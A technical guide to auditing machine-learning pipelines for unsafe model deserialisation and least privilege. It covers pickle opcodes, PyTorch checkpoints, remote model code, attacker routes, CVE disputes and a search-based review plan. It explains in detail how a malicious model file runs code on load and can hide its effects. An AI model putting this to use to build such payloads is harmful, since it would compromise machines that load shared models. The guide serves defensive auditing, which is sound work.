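# Auditing model-loading code for unsafe deserialisation and reviewing AI pipelines for least privilege

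## What happens when a program loads a model file

A trained machine-learning model is mostly a large set of numbers, called weights, and people share models as files. To use a model, a program has to turn the bytes in the file back into objects in memory. This step is called deserialisation, and the reverse, writing objects out as bytes, is called serialisation. For many formats, such as JSON, deserialisation only reads data such as numbers, strings and lists. But files in several common model formats can also hold instructions that the loading program carries out, so someone who loads a downloaded model may in effect be running a program written by a stranger.

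Auditing model-loading code and reviewing a pipeline for least privilege both require knowing what the loader does with a file's bytes. Auditors look for calls that deserialise files unsafely, work out which of them an outsider can reach, and replace or restrict them. Least-privilege reviewers assume that a malicious file will eventually get through, and limit what it could do from inside each stage of the pipeline.

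### Pickle files are programs

Most of the risk comes from pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format. Pickle can store almost any Python object in a single call, and PyTorch, the main library for building models, uses it by default. Safer formats exist, but pickle is still common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found that about 44.9% still contained pickle models in March 2025.

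A pickle file is a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, for a small interpreter that the comments in Python's source code call the pickle machine. Opcodes put objects on a stack and take them off it. The machine also has a memo, a numbered store for objects that later opcodes reuse. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP, and then returns the object on top of the stack as the result.

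*Never a dill moment* (Trail of Bits, 2021) argues that the pickle machine's limited capabilities do not make it harmless, because some of its opcodes pass control to ordinary Python, which has everything the machine lacks.

Pickle needs such opcodes because programmers can define their own classes. Numbers, strings and lists have dedicated opcodes, but the pickle machine cannot have built-in instructions for rebuilding objects of every possible class. Kerr and Warsaw explain in *pickle*, the module's official documentation, that the file stores a class or function only by its module and name, without any of its code. So the loader has to look up the name on the local machine and call something to rebuild the object.

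### A harmless pickle, opcode by opcode

Python's source includes a test that shows all of this in 118 bytes. The test pickles a list that contains the same object twice, an instance of the class `_Example` with one attribute, `value`, set to 42. The table follows the pickle in the oldest version of the format. It omits the PUT opcodes, which only save a copy of the top object in the memo.

| Position | Opcode | Effect | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
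|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | MARK, LIST | Makes an empty list | list |
| 5 | GLOBAL | Imports the module `copy_reg` and fetches its function `_reconstructor` | list, function |
| 33 | MARK | Marks where a group of arguments begins | list, function, mark |
| 34 | GLOBAL | Fetches the class `_Example` | list, function, mark, `_Example` |
| 59 | GLOBAL | Fetches Python's base class `object` | list, function, mark, `_Example`, `object` |
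| 82–83 | NONE, TUPLE | Adds an empty value and packs the three arguments together | list, function, arguments |
| 87 | REDUCE | Calls the function with those arguments | list, blank `_Example` object |
| 91–110 | MARK, DICT, UNICODE, INT, SETITEM | Makes a dictionary that maps `value` to 42 | list, blank object, dictionary |
| 111 | BUILD | Copies the dictionary into the object's attributes | list, finished object |
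| 112 | APPEND | Adds the object to the list | list of one |
| 113–116 | GET, APPEND | Takes the same object from the memo and adds it again | list of two |
| 117 | STOP | Returns the list to the caller | empty |

Three of these opcodes matter for security.

GLOBAL reads a module name and an object name from the file. The `find_class` method in Python's unpickler then imports the module and fetches the object. A function or class that a pickle file refers to in this way is called a global. For old files, `find_class` also translates old names, such as `copy_reg` to `copyreg`. By default, it doesn't check whether a data file should be allowed to use the name. Importing a module also runs the module's top-level code, which is why Trail of Bits counts GLOBAL as dangerous even when no call follows it. The module must already be importable on the loading machine, but this offers little protection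 because Python's standard library includes functions that run shell commands.

REDUCE takes the arguments off the stack, calls the function underneath them and leaves the return value in the function's place. In the test, the function only creates a blank `_Example` object. If the file has a different name in GLOBAL and different arguments, REDUCE calls that function with those arguments. The opcode is named after `__reduce__`, a method that lets a class specify which function and arguments to record when a program saves an object. Checking every `__reduce__` method in a codebase reveals little about safety, because these methods run when an object is saved. The loader reads only the recorded name and arguments, which an attacker can write directly into a file.

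BUILD gives the new object its state. If the object's class defines `__setstate__`, BUILD calls that method with data from the file; otherwise, as here, it copies the data into the object's attributes. Kerr and Warsaw give a non-malicious example of the first case, a `TextReader` class that reads a text file line by line. Its `__setstate__` method reopens the file and reads forward to the line where the object had stopped. The filename is part of the saved state, so whoever writes the pickle decides which file the loading machine opens.

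REDUCE makes its call at position 87, before STOP ends the run at position 117 and the caller receives the list. If a program loads a pickle and then checks that it got a dictionary of tensors, the check comes too late to prevent such a call, and so does catching an exception from the load. The result may also look normal. When Trail of Bits added a harmless print statement to a pickled list, loading the altered file printed the message and then returned the original list.

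Other opcodes do similar jobs to GLOBAL and REDUCE. Newer versions of the format use STACK_GLOBAL, which takes the two names from the stack, and NEWOBJ, which creates an object by calling its class's `__new__` method. Two older opcodes, INST and OBJ, can also call a class. Python never removes an opcode, so a current loader accepts all of them, and someone reading a listing by hand needs to know them all.

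Up to version 2.2, Python's unpickler refused to call a function unless its author had marked or registered it as safe. Version 2.3 removed these checks, and comments in Python's source describe the change as giving up "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. Nobody had done the security analysis needed to promise safety, and the developers saw no use that would justify the work. Kerr and Warsaw's documentation now opens by warning readers never to unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source or been tampered with.

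To inspect a pickle without running it, a reviewer can use `python -m pickletools`, which lists the file's opcodes without executing them, according to the *pickletools* documentation. The similar-looking `python -m pickle` loads the file to display it, and so runs whatever the file contains.

### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

A checkpoint is a file that holds a model's saved weights, sometimes with other objects. PyTorch's usually end in `.pt` or `.pth`, and neither ending reveals that there is a pickle inside. As PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes, the save function has by default written an uncompressed ZIP archive since version 1.6.0. The archive contains:

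- `data.pkl`, a pickle of the object that the program saved, without the bulk numbers
- `data/`, a folder with one file for each storage, a storage being the block of numbers behind one or more tensors (the arrays that make up a model)
- `byteorder`, a short string recording how the saving machine ordered its bytes (added in version 2.1.0)
- `version`, a version number for the loader

Nearly all of a large checkpoint's size is in `data/`, whose files are plain numbers. `data.pkl` is the part that can run code. It describes how to assemble the tensors and points to the storages they need. Programs can still save checkpoints in the older, non-ZIP format, which doesn't have this layout. Tensors from some devices, such as accelerator chips that PyTorch drives through a compiler called XLA, go into the pickle itself, in which case `data/` may be missing.

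The contents of `data.pkl` depend on whether the programmer saved the whole model object or only its state dict. A pickle of the whole object refers by name to the model's class and any other classes the object uses, and the loading machine must have all of them. A state dict is a dictionary that maps parameter names to tensors and holds no model code. For a batch-normalisation layer, which rescales its inputs, the state dict has five entries: a weight, a bias, a running mean, a running variance and a count of batches. The loading program builds the model from its own source code and then copies these values in.

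PyTorch recommends state dicts for compatibility reasons, but they also help security. Loading one requires only a few known functions, so a loader can allow only those. PyTorch's restricted loading, called weights-only mode, relies on this. For an old checkpoint that contains a whole model, PyTorch advises turning the mode off.

A project that "only uses state dicts" can still be unsafe. Legitimate programs may save nothing else, but the files are still pickles, and if the loading call accepts any pickle, an attacker can supply one that runs malicious code and then returns a valid state dict. The presence of GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes doesn't show whether a file is malicious, because ordinary state dicts also use them to rebuild their tensors.

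### Code that arrives beside the weights

Besides pickle files, a model repository can contain Python files that a library downloads and runs when it loads the model. This remote model code is a risk whether or not the model uses pickle.

Libraries such as Hugging Face's `transformers` already contain code for standard designs, so a configuration file is enough to describe a model of that kind. A model with a new attention mechanism or a new way of encoding word positions needs code that the library does not have, and unless that code ships with the model, every user has to rewrite it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model-sharing platforms, so the practice is not rare.

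One example is the language model DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration class. A user who loads the model through `transformers` with `trust_remote_code=True` downloads and runs that file. PyTorch Hub, PyTorch's model-sharing service, has a similar setting called `trust_repo`. The libraries import files with certain names, such as `hubconf.py` or those beginning with `modeling_`, and run them with the same privileges as any other local Python process.

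A repository can include a Python file that runs when the model is loaded, whatever format the weights are in. Even storing them in safetensors, which cannot specify code to run, does not prevent this. A team that has removed every pickle from its pipeline has therefore dealt with only one of the two ways that loading a model can run code.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker here can influence the bytes or Python files that a program loads, and needs no account on the machine that loads them. An attacker can gain this influence in four ways.

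A malicious uploader publishes a harmful model under their own name. According to Siddiq and colleagues, the attacker would likely copy a popular model, change its code and offer the result as an improved or compatible version. Kellas and colleagues cite several earlier findings of malicious pickle models on Hugging Face.

A hijacked account is harder to guard against by judgement alone. The attacker steals a respected maintainer's password or access token and replaces files in the real repository. Download counts and verification badges then make the replaced files look trustworthy, so a user who would never run a stranger's code may run them.

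The third way is to change a stored copy of the model rather than the one in the public repository. Many organisations keep copies in a cloud storage bucket, an internal mirror or a cache on local disk, and anyone who can write to such a copy can change what code runs each time it is loaded. Siddiq and colleagues point out that a poisoned cache keeps working without further network traffic. Write access to a folder of models, which looks like an ordinary permission, therefore lets its holder run code on every machine that loads from that folder.

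The last way is through a network connection rather than a model file. Kerr and Warsaw mention that programs can send pickles across a network as well as save them, and a service that unpickles what it receives gives the sender the same power as a file's author. Scanning stored models won't detect this because the pickle isn't stored.

In each case the attacker gains the rights of the loading process. If a researcher loads the model in a notebook on a laptop, those rights usually include access to the researcher's files, saved passwords, access tokens and company network. On a training server they may include cloud credentials and the training data. According to Kellas and colleagues, malicious pickles on Hugging Face have collected details of the machine, stolen credentials and opened reverse shells, which give the attacker a command line on the victim's computer. Trail of Bits built a demonstration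 model that lists the files in the current directory and sends them to a remote server. They also note that injected code could alter the model itself as it loads. The change could be limited to machines with a certain hostname or to a certain time of day, so a test on another machine or at another time would miss it.

### Least privilege

The damage depends on the rights of the loading process, so reducing those rights reduces the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes least privilege among its eight design principles for protecting stored information. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

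"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" argues that least privilege reduces the harm an accident or error can do. The principle also makes auditing easier, because if few programs hold a given privilege, few need checking when someone asks how it came to be misused.

A job that converts checkpoints from one format to another only has to read one file and write another. It doesn't need internet access, the training data or the production database password, but it may well have all three if it runs under a general-purpose account. If that access is removed, a malicious pickle can still run, but its code can read only the model file and can't send it anywhere.

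## Planning the review: how a machine-learning pipeline differs from conventional software

Reviewers of an ordinary application usually trace the data users can send, check its libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities, read code changes before they go live, and install patches. A machine-learning pipeline needs the same steps, but a malicious model file can get past all four. A reviewer who relies on them alone may therefore find no problems in a pipeline that routinely runs code from untrusted sources.

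### What the usual steps miss

In conventional software, a reviewer traces user input from the web forms, uploads and network requests that outsiders control to any dangerous function. In a training pipeline, the dangerous data often starts somewhere else. For example, a nightly job may call `torch.load` on a file in the company's own storage bucket, which looks like a program reading its own settings. Anyone with write access to the bucket controls what the job runs, so the reviewer should treat every model file the pipeline loads as outside input until someone has shown who can write to it.

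Dependency checks have a similar gap. A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, often with a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the package changes. Models rarely appear in it, because the program fetches them at run time by repository name or storage path, and the files under that name or path may change. A scanner that compares the lock file with vulnerability lists therefore has no entry to check for these models. Those lists also mostly describe flaws in released software, rather than malicious checkpoints uploaded to model-sharing sites.

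Code review can miss a change to a model, because replacing the file behind a bucket path leaves the source code the same. The Python files that ship with some models, which Siddiq and colleagues studied, also come from outside the project's repository. When a new model does go through review, the change may be one line containing its name, while the model's files run to many gigabytes. A reviewer can list the pickle instructions in a checkpoint and see which functions they call, but nobody can read the weights as they would read source code. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2025) notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends vetting models before use, but that this is hard to do with a black box.

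Upgrading libraries may not remove unsafe loading, because it is often a choice that a programmer wrote into the application. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has normally used weights-only mode by default. But a call that sets `weights_only=False`, as PyTorch advises for old whole-model checkpoints, overrides the default, so the load remains unrestricted after the upgrade.

Conventional reviews also concentrate on production servers, whereas in machine learning the most exposed machine may be a researcher's laptop. According to the software blog Made of Bugs, researchers like pickle because the same few people write and run most of the code, often with little distinction between development and production and no outside users or data. The blog concludes that pickle's practical risk is much lower in this setting, though not zero. That is fair for a team that loads only files it made itself,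 but not once someone downloads a model.

### What developers of AI projects report

Nguyen and colleagues give some idea of how often such problems come up. They took the 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one like and one download in January 2025, followed links from the models' pages to GitHub, and collected about 2.2 million discussions and issues from the two sites. Only about 1% of the issues contained an obvious security keyword, so they trained a small language model, distilBERT, on hand-labelled posts and used it to find security discussions that a keyword search would miss. This gave them 312,868 posts, from which they read a sample of 753 and sorted the contents into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution.

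Unsafe deserialisation accounted for 85 of the 229 code-execution problems in the sample. Developers had proposed fixes, such as moving to safetensors or blocking pickle unless the user sets an environment variable. Nguyen and colleagues counted 164 issues in the models themselves, such as manipulated prompts or harmful output, but only 33 solutions.

"Security issue" is a broad category here. The largest group, at 325, consists of incompatible files, frameworks and libraries that cause crashes or instability. About 13% of the posts that the classifier flagged did not concern security, and the researchers removed them from the sample. One author assigned the initial labels and another reviewed the scheme, so there is no measure of how far two independent readers would have agreed. A reviewer should still expect to find unsafe file loading, but the 85 reports can't be used to estimate what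 share of projects have the problem, because the posts come only from open-source projects and show what people chose to write about.

Some of the posts describe faults that a search for unsafe loaders would not find. In a Keras tuning project, developers reported automation tokens with permission to write to everything. An attacker who compromised one dependency could have used them to take over the repository and publish malicious packages. Users of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, ran it with an option that accepts connections from any address, and according to one post this exposed more than 1,000 copies to the internet.

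Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about one in a thousand, linked to a CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability in a particular product. Many of the others were crashes or questions that would never qualify for one. But unsafe model loading often has no CVE number because the loader's maintainers don't consider it a vulnerability.

### PyTorch's position: models are programs

The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. The maintainers don't count issues covered in the policy's section on using PyTorch securely as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. That section covers untrusted models, so under this policy a malicious checkpoint that runs code through an unrestricted load is not a PyTorch vulnerability.

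The maintainers instead advise users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine, and to get the weights and the Python code separately. They prefer safetensors for sharing weights and say that loading an untrusted checkpoint with `weights_only=False` "MUST never be done". A model that receives untrusted input should have only the permissions it strictly needs.

The same part of the policy covers PyTorch's tools for spreading work across several machines. For speed, these tools have no authorisation or encryption, and they run whatever work they receive. Anyone with access to the network can run code with the rights of the user who started the program. The maintainers intend the tools for internal networks only, so a reviewer has to check that the network is closed.

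That edition also described weights-only mode as "secure to our knowledge", but with a larger attack surface than safetensors. On 27 October 2025 PyTorch changed the policy and the loading documentation to record the mode's limitations. The documentation now warns that the mode doesn't stop denial-of-service attacks, which crash or stall a program, and that memory corruption may still be possible. Any risk assessment that relies on the older wording needs updating.

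PyTorch's position is reasonable, since running a malicious script doesn't make a Python interpreter faulty. But people who would never run an unknown script will happily load an unknown model. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined five widely used frameworks and found that each offers at least one format in which loading can run arbitrary code by design. They conclude that most frameworks and model-sharing sites address the risk partially at best, often by shifting responsibility to the user. Who is right hardly matters for planning a review, because PyTorch leaves the unrestricted loader available and the team that calls it has to control which files reach it.

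### Why vulnerability feeds are a poor guide

Many organisations can assign CVE numbers without the agreement of the project concerned. In March 2025 huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting bugs, published one for PyTorch's remote-call framework, which deserialises objects that other machines send to it. OpenCVE's entry for *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) shows a severity of 9.8 out of 10, then a rejection on 1 April. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2024-7804* (2025), was withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch", and Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7804* gives the same reason.

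Similar reports have been handled differently. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) still lists code execution through another distributed feature, `RemoteModule`, but notes that several parties dispute the entry because the behaviour is intended. In *Bug#1072969*, Bonaccorso (2024) closed a Debian report about CVE-2024-5480 as a non-issue, although the CVE number was still valid. None of these decisions made the features safer on an open network. When a rejected CVE number disappears from a team's dashboard, the team should still check whether it uses the feature and who can connect to it.

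PyTorch does fix cases where weights-only mode fails to give the protection it promises. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) rates one of these, CVE-2025-32434, as critical. A contributor explained in Red Hat's bug tracker that files in an old tar format loaded without restriction even when the caller had turned the mode on. Version 2.6.0 fixed this. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory. Version 2.10.0 fixed it. Keras, another framework, also promises protection through its "safe mode", and Digregorio and colleagues obtained the first official CVE numbers against it. A framework can receive a CVE for failing to load files as safely as it promises, whereas an openly unsafe loader is working as documented.

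In a March 2026 case, *Submit #774681* (ez-lbz, 2026) reported that `torch.export.load`, which reads PyTorch's `.pt2` files, has no setting to enforce safe loading. It can fall back to unrestricted pickle if the file specifies pickle or triggers a particular error. The report became CVE-2026-4538. OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) scores the flaw 1.9 (low), while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) scores the same flaw 7.8 (high). A team that acts only on high scores would fix or ignore it depending on which entry its scanner reads. Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* calls the problem minor and lists no fixed version.

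A team can learn from a vulnerability feed that its version of PyTorch has a recorded flaw, but not that its own code passes untrusted files to an unrestricted loader. If the team publishes that code, someone may eventually assign the project a CVE number for making the call, but internal code will probably never get one. The reviewer should record every such call that an attacker can reach as a finding, even without a CVE number, and base its severity on what the loading process can access.

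Feeds are still useful for the flaws they cover, as long as someone checks the installed version. CVE-2025-32434 still affected Fedora 42 in December 2025, eight months after it was published. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists packaged versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable.

### What stays the same

A machine-learning pipeline still needs a conventional software review. Nguyen and colleagues counted 201 dependency problems in their sample, most often outdated packages with known vulnerabilities. They also describe how attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, that installed hidden cryptocurrency miners. Developers noticed discrepancies in the published package and warned one another on GitHub. The attack involved no model file, and a lock file that pinned an earlier release would have blocked the malicious ones.

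Official guidance supports this view. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), numbered SP 800-218A, as a supplement to its general framework for secure development. The supplement applies to organisations that produce models, build AI systems or acquire them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guideline on the Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI*. It therefore covers a company that builds on a downloaded model.

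The *SSDF-AI* mapping from P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risk, describes the document's numbered tasks in plain terms, and most would be familiar to any software team. The tasks include a security design review (PW.1.1), a code review policy (PW.7.1), release integrity (PS.2.1), and supplying a record of where software came from and a list of its components (PS.3.2). They give a reviewer headings that a customer or auditor may recognise, but a team can have a code review policy and still load untrusted pickle files. In March 2026 NIST listed SP 800-218A and version 1.1 of the general framework, from 2022, as final. Anyone who has to show conformity should check for newer versions.

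### A review plan

The review should cover every place where a model enters the pipeline, is stored or runs. Reviewers need only read access to the source code, including notebooks, and to the cloud accounts' permission settings. They shouldn't open unfamiliar model files on their own machines.

| Stage | What to find out | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining models | Where models come from and who may add a source | A list of models with their sources and exact revisions; supplier contracts |
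| Storage | Who can replace a stored model | Permissions on buckets, mirrors, shared folders and caches |
| Notebooks | What a session can reach when it loads an outside model | Notebooks, their software images, and the accounts and tokens they use |
| Training, conversion and evaluation | Which checkpoints each job loads, and whether machines accept pickled messages | Job definitions, cloud roles and network rules |
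| Build and release | Whether files can change after approval | Build settings, lock files and cache settings |
| Serving | Which models load at start-up or at a user's request | Deployment files and rules for outgoing connections |

Reviewers can compare the pipeline's build stage with PyTorch's release rules. PyTorch builds its binaries on machines that exist only for that build, without shared caches, and keeps the upload credentials out of the repository's secret store.

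The work goes best in this order:

1. Follow one real model from download to serving, together with the engineers who run the pipeline. Diagrams are often out of date, and this usually turns up a copy or a script that nobody had listed.
2. Remove any credentials that a stage plainly doesn't use. This is quick, and it limits the damage while the slower work goes on.
3. List every call that can run code from a model, including calls inside libraries.
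4. Decide which of these calls an attacker can reach, and start with those whose process has the most access.
5. Replace or restrict the unsafe calls, and test that the checkpoints the team needs still load.
6. Add model scanning and signature checks, then cut each stage's remaining rights to what its task requires. Adding a scanner before step 3 is tempting, but it may leave loading paths that bypass the scanner.

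A clean vulnerability scan isn't enough to close the review. It is finished when the team can show that:

- every stage in the table has an owner and a record of what the reviewer checked, even where the reviewer found nothing
- the team has replaced or restricted every unsafe call, or has listed it as an exception with a reason, an owner and an expiry date
- every model in use has a recorded source and digest
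- someone has tested the limits on each stage, for example by confirming that a conversion job really can't connect to the internet
- the build fails when a programmer adds a new unsafe call

A new source of models, a new stage or a major framework upgrade reopens the part of the review that it affects.

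## Listing every call that can run code from a model

The auditor lists every place where a program converts external data into objects or runs code that came with a model. `pickle.load` is the obvious call to include, but most machine-learning code uses pickle through other functions, and several dangerous calls don't involve pickle.

The table lists the common calls in Python projects that can run code from a model. Where it gives no safer setting for a call, the team has to change the file format or isolate the process that loads the file.

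| Call | Dangerous form | Safer form | Default, and when it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pickle.load`, `pickle.loads` | Any call on outside data | An `Unpickler` subclass whose `find_class` accepts only listed names | Unrestricted since Python 2.3 |
| `dill.load`, `cloudpickle.load`, `joblib.load`, `pandas.read_pickle` | Any call on outside data | No safe setting; use a data-only format | Unrestricted; no change |
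| `numpy.load` | `allow_pickle=True` | `allow_pickle=False` | `False` since NumPy 1.16.3 |
| `torch.load` | `weights_only=False`, or any `pickle_module` | `weights_only=True`, written out | `True` since PyTorch 2.6 |
| `torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url` | No `weights_only` argument | `weights_only=True` | Documented as `False` in July 2026 |
| `keras.models.load_model` | `safe_mode=False`, or an older HDF5 file | A `.keras` file with `safe_mode=True` | `True` since Keras 2.13 |
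| `torch.jit.load`, `tf.saved_model.load` | Any outside file | No safe setting; load weights into the team's own model code | No restricted mode |
| `from_pretrained` in Transformers | `trust_remote_code=True` | `False`, a pinned revision and version 5.3.0 or later | `False`, but some versions failed to enforce it |
| `torch.hub.load`, `list` and `help` | `trust_repo=True`; before 2.11, also no argument | The team's own model code, with weights loaded separately | `"check"` since PyTorch 2.11 |
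| `DiffusionPipeline.from_pretrained` | `trust_remote_code=True` or an outside `custom_pipeline` | Neither, with a pinned revision and version 0.38.0 or later | `False`, but versions before 0.38.0 failed to enforce it |
| `yaml.load` | `Loader=yaml.Loader` or `yaml.UnsafeLoader` | `yaml.safe_load` | Unsafe before PyYAML 5.1; no default loader since 6.0 |
| `hydra.utils.instantiate` | A configuration that outsiders can edit | A fixed list of permitted classes in the code | No allowlist by default |
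| `recv_pyobj` in PyZMQ, `recv` on a `multiprocessing` connection | Any socket an outsider can reach | JSON or another data-only message format | Always unpickles |

### Pickle and the functions that wrap it

`dill`, `cloudpickle`, `joblib` and pandas rely on Python's unpickler or an extended version of it, so none of them is safer than `pickle.load`. Semgrep, a company that makes a code-searching tool, adds `jsonpickle` and `shelve` to the list. Their names can mislead a reviewer, because `jsonpickle` stores its data as JSON but can still rebuild arbitrary Python objects, and `shelve` looks like a small database but stores its data as pickles.

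`cloudpickle` can store a function's code in the file, whereas plain pickle stores only the function's name. Ordinary `pickle.load` opens that file on a machine with `cloudpickle` installed, so a search for `cloudpickle` may find the script that writes the file but miss the service that reads it.

`numpy.load` needs pickle only for arrays of Python objects. Loading one with `allow_pickle` off raises an error that mentions the setting, and programmers often respond by turning it on. The auditor should check what the array contains, since a table of numbers or short strings rarely needs to be an object array.

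PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced the weights-only default in `torch.load` after warnings since version 2.4. According to PyTorch's serialisation notes, the default applies only if the caller doesn't pass `pickle_module`, so a call such as `torch.load(path, pickle_module=dill)` belongs in the inventory whatever the version. Options such as `errors=`, which the function forwards to the unpickler, can also be a clue that a call belongs there, because they work only with weights-only mode off, according to PyTorch's *torch.load*.

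`torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url` downloads a checkpoint from a web address and loads it. Despite its name, it can load more than state dicts by default. PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), a documentation page last updated in July 2026, still gives `weights_only=False` as the default, long after `torch.load` changed its default. The function compares the download with a digest in the filename only if the caller sets `check_hash=True`, and the filename may contain as few as eight hexadecimal digits of the digest. An attacker could search through the roughly 4.3 billion possible values, so the check is good for catching damaged downloads but much weaker against deliberate replacement.

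### Formats that carry code or operators

A Keras Lambda layer can wrap any Python function. Keras saves the function's compiled code in the model file and rebuilds the function when the model is loaded. Safe mode blocks this rebuilding, but only for the newer `.keras` format, so `safe_mode=True` may give no protection when loading an older HDF5 file (usually `.h5`). Safe mode has also had flaws, so the inventory needs to include the Keras version and file format as well as the `safe_mode` setting.

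PyTorch can save a model as TorchScript, a subset of Python that it compiles and stores with the weights. TorchScript can't simply import a module and call a shell command, as a pickle can, but it can use PyTorch's operators, at least one of which reads a file from disk. TensorFlow's SavedModel format has a similar problem because it stores a graph of operators, which can include ones that read and write files. Calls that load either format belong on the list, but at a lower priority than an unrestricted pickle load.

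### Code downloaded with the model

The Transformers setting for remote model code, `trust_remote_code`, is off by default. Up to version 2.10, PyTorch Hub by default printed a warning, then downloaded and ran code from an unknown repository. Version 2.11 changed the default to `"check"`, which asks the user to confirm first, according to PyTorch's release notes. PyTorch Hub's setting also applies to `torch.hub.list` and `torch.hub.help`, because listing a repository's models or reading their help text runs its `hubconf.py` file.

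Setting `trust_repo=True` also adds the repository to a list of trusted repositories in the local cache, which later calls that use `"check"` consult before prompting the user. One script that sets `True` can therefore suppress the prompt for that repository in every other script that shares the cache. Scheduled jobs are a likely place to find this setting, since nobody is there to answer a prompt.

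Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generation models, also has a `custom_pipeline` argument. It can specify a Python file in a different repository from the model's, so the auditor has to record both repositories.

### Configuration that names a class

Some configuration files can name a Python function for the program to call. PyYAML's unsafe loaders accept tags that name a function and give its arguments, much as GLOBAL and REDUCE do in a pickle. The warning in Semgrep's guide that PyYAML loads unsafely by default is true only of old versions. PyYAML 5.1 switched to a more restricted default loader, and 6.0 required callers to specify one. A search still finds old code, as well as new code that names an unsafe loader.

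Many training projects use the configuration framework Hydra. Its `instantiate` function reads the `_target_` key, imports whatever it names and calls it with the neighbouring keys as arguments. Researchers like this because they can change an optimiser or a dataset by editing a text file. But `_target_` can name any function that Python can import, including ones the project's developers never meant to expose.

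This is no worse than ordinary source code if the configuration lives in the team's repository and goes through code review. It becomes a finding when the configuration arrives inside a model archive, or when users of a service can override its values. Many projects have also written their own version with `importlib.import_module` and `getattr`, which has the same weakness.

A configuration value can also cause a file to be unpickled. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found an example in NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building speech and language models. A user-controlled configuration parameter makes one of its speech components pass a file to `joblib.load`, which uses pickle. Someone reading only the code that calls NeMo would see a model being restored but not the call to `joblib.load`.

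### Objects sent between processes

A large model often runs as several processes, with one taking requests and others doing the computation on separate chips. These processes exchange messages, and pickle is the quickest way to implement this. PyZMQ, a common messaging library, has `recv_pyobj`, which receives a message and unpickles it in one call. The `recv` method on connections in Python's `multiprocessing` module does the same. PyTorch's distributed functions for sending whole objects, such as `broadcast_object_list`, also use pickle.

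For each of these calls, the inventory should give the address and port the process listens on, because a socket that accepts connections only from the same machine is much less exposed than one that listens on every network interface.

### A first text search

A text search is a crude tool, but it takes minutes and gives the auditor something to work from. This command searches every tracked file in a Git repository, including its submodules:

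```
git grep -nIiE --recurse-submodules \
  -e 'pickle|dill|joblib|shelve' \
  -e '(torch|hub|jit|np|numpy|saved_model|yaml)\.load' \
  -e 'load_model|load_state_dict_from_url|(unsafe|full)_load' \
  -e 'weights_only|safe_mode|custom_pipeline|from_pretrained' \
  -e 'trust[_-](remote[_-]code|repo)' \
  -e '_target_|instantiate\(|import_module' \
  -e 'recv_pyobj|_object_list|distributed\.rpc|multiprocessing'
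```

The search ignores case, so it catches environment variables as well as Python arguments. It also allows a hyphen in place of an underscore, because inference servers such as vLLM take `--trust-remote-code` on the command line. It doesn't filter by file type. Restricting the search to `.py` files is a common mistake, since shell scripts and container files can change how every Python file behaves.

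In an invented project, the results might include these lines:

```
docker/train.Dockerfile:14:ENV TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1
notebooks/eval.ipynb:212:    "ckpt = torch.load(path, weights_only=False)\n",
scripts/serve.sh:9:  --trust-remote-code \
src/cache.py:31:    return joblib.load(path)
src/train.py:88:state = torch.load(args.resume)
```

Even on a current version of PyTorch, the last line loads checkpoints without restriction if `train.py` runs in the container that the first line configures. According to PyTorch's list of environment variables, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` turns weights-only mode off for any call that doesn't set `weights_only`. Someone who read only the Python code would think the call was safe.

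A second variable, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, does the opposite and is stronger, because it turns the mode on even for calls that pass `weights_only=False`. The two names differ by one word, so they are easy to confuse in a long list of settings.

The search will return far more matches than real problems. In a typical project, many of the matches will come from `from_pretrained` and `multiprocessing`, and most will turn out to be fine. Ruling out a match after checking it is still better than narrowing the search pattern to shorten the list.

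### What the search misses

A file may import pickle under an alias, with `import pickle as pkl`, and then call `pkl.load(f)`. The search returns the import but not the call, so auditors should open every file with a matching import, even if no call in it matched. Filtering for lines that contain both `torch.load(` and `weights_only=False` also misses calls where the two are on different lines.

**Wrappers.** Most teams wrap `torch.load` in a function with a name like `load_checkpoint`. The search finds the `torch.load` call inside the wrapper but misses the many places that call the wrapper. Those places matter more, because one may load the team's own output while another loads whatever a customer uploaded. To find them, the auditor can add the wrapper's name to the search pattern and search again, repeating this for each new wrapper until no more appear.

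`git grep` searches committed notebooks, but many notebooks sit on shared drives or in a hosted notebook service. Environment variables may also be set outside the repository, on a build system's settings page or in a cluster's secret store, so the reliable check is to list them inside each running container.

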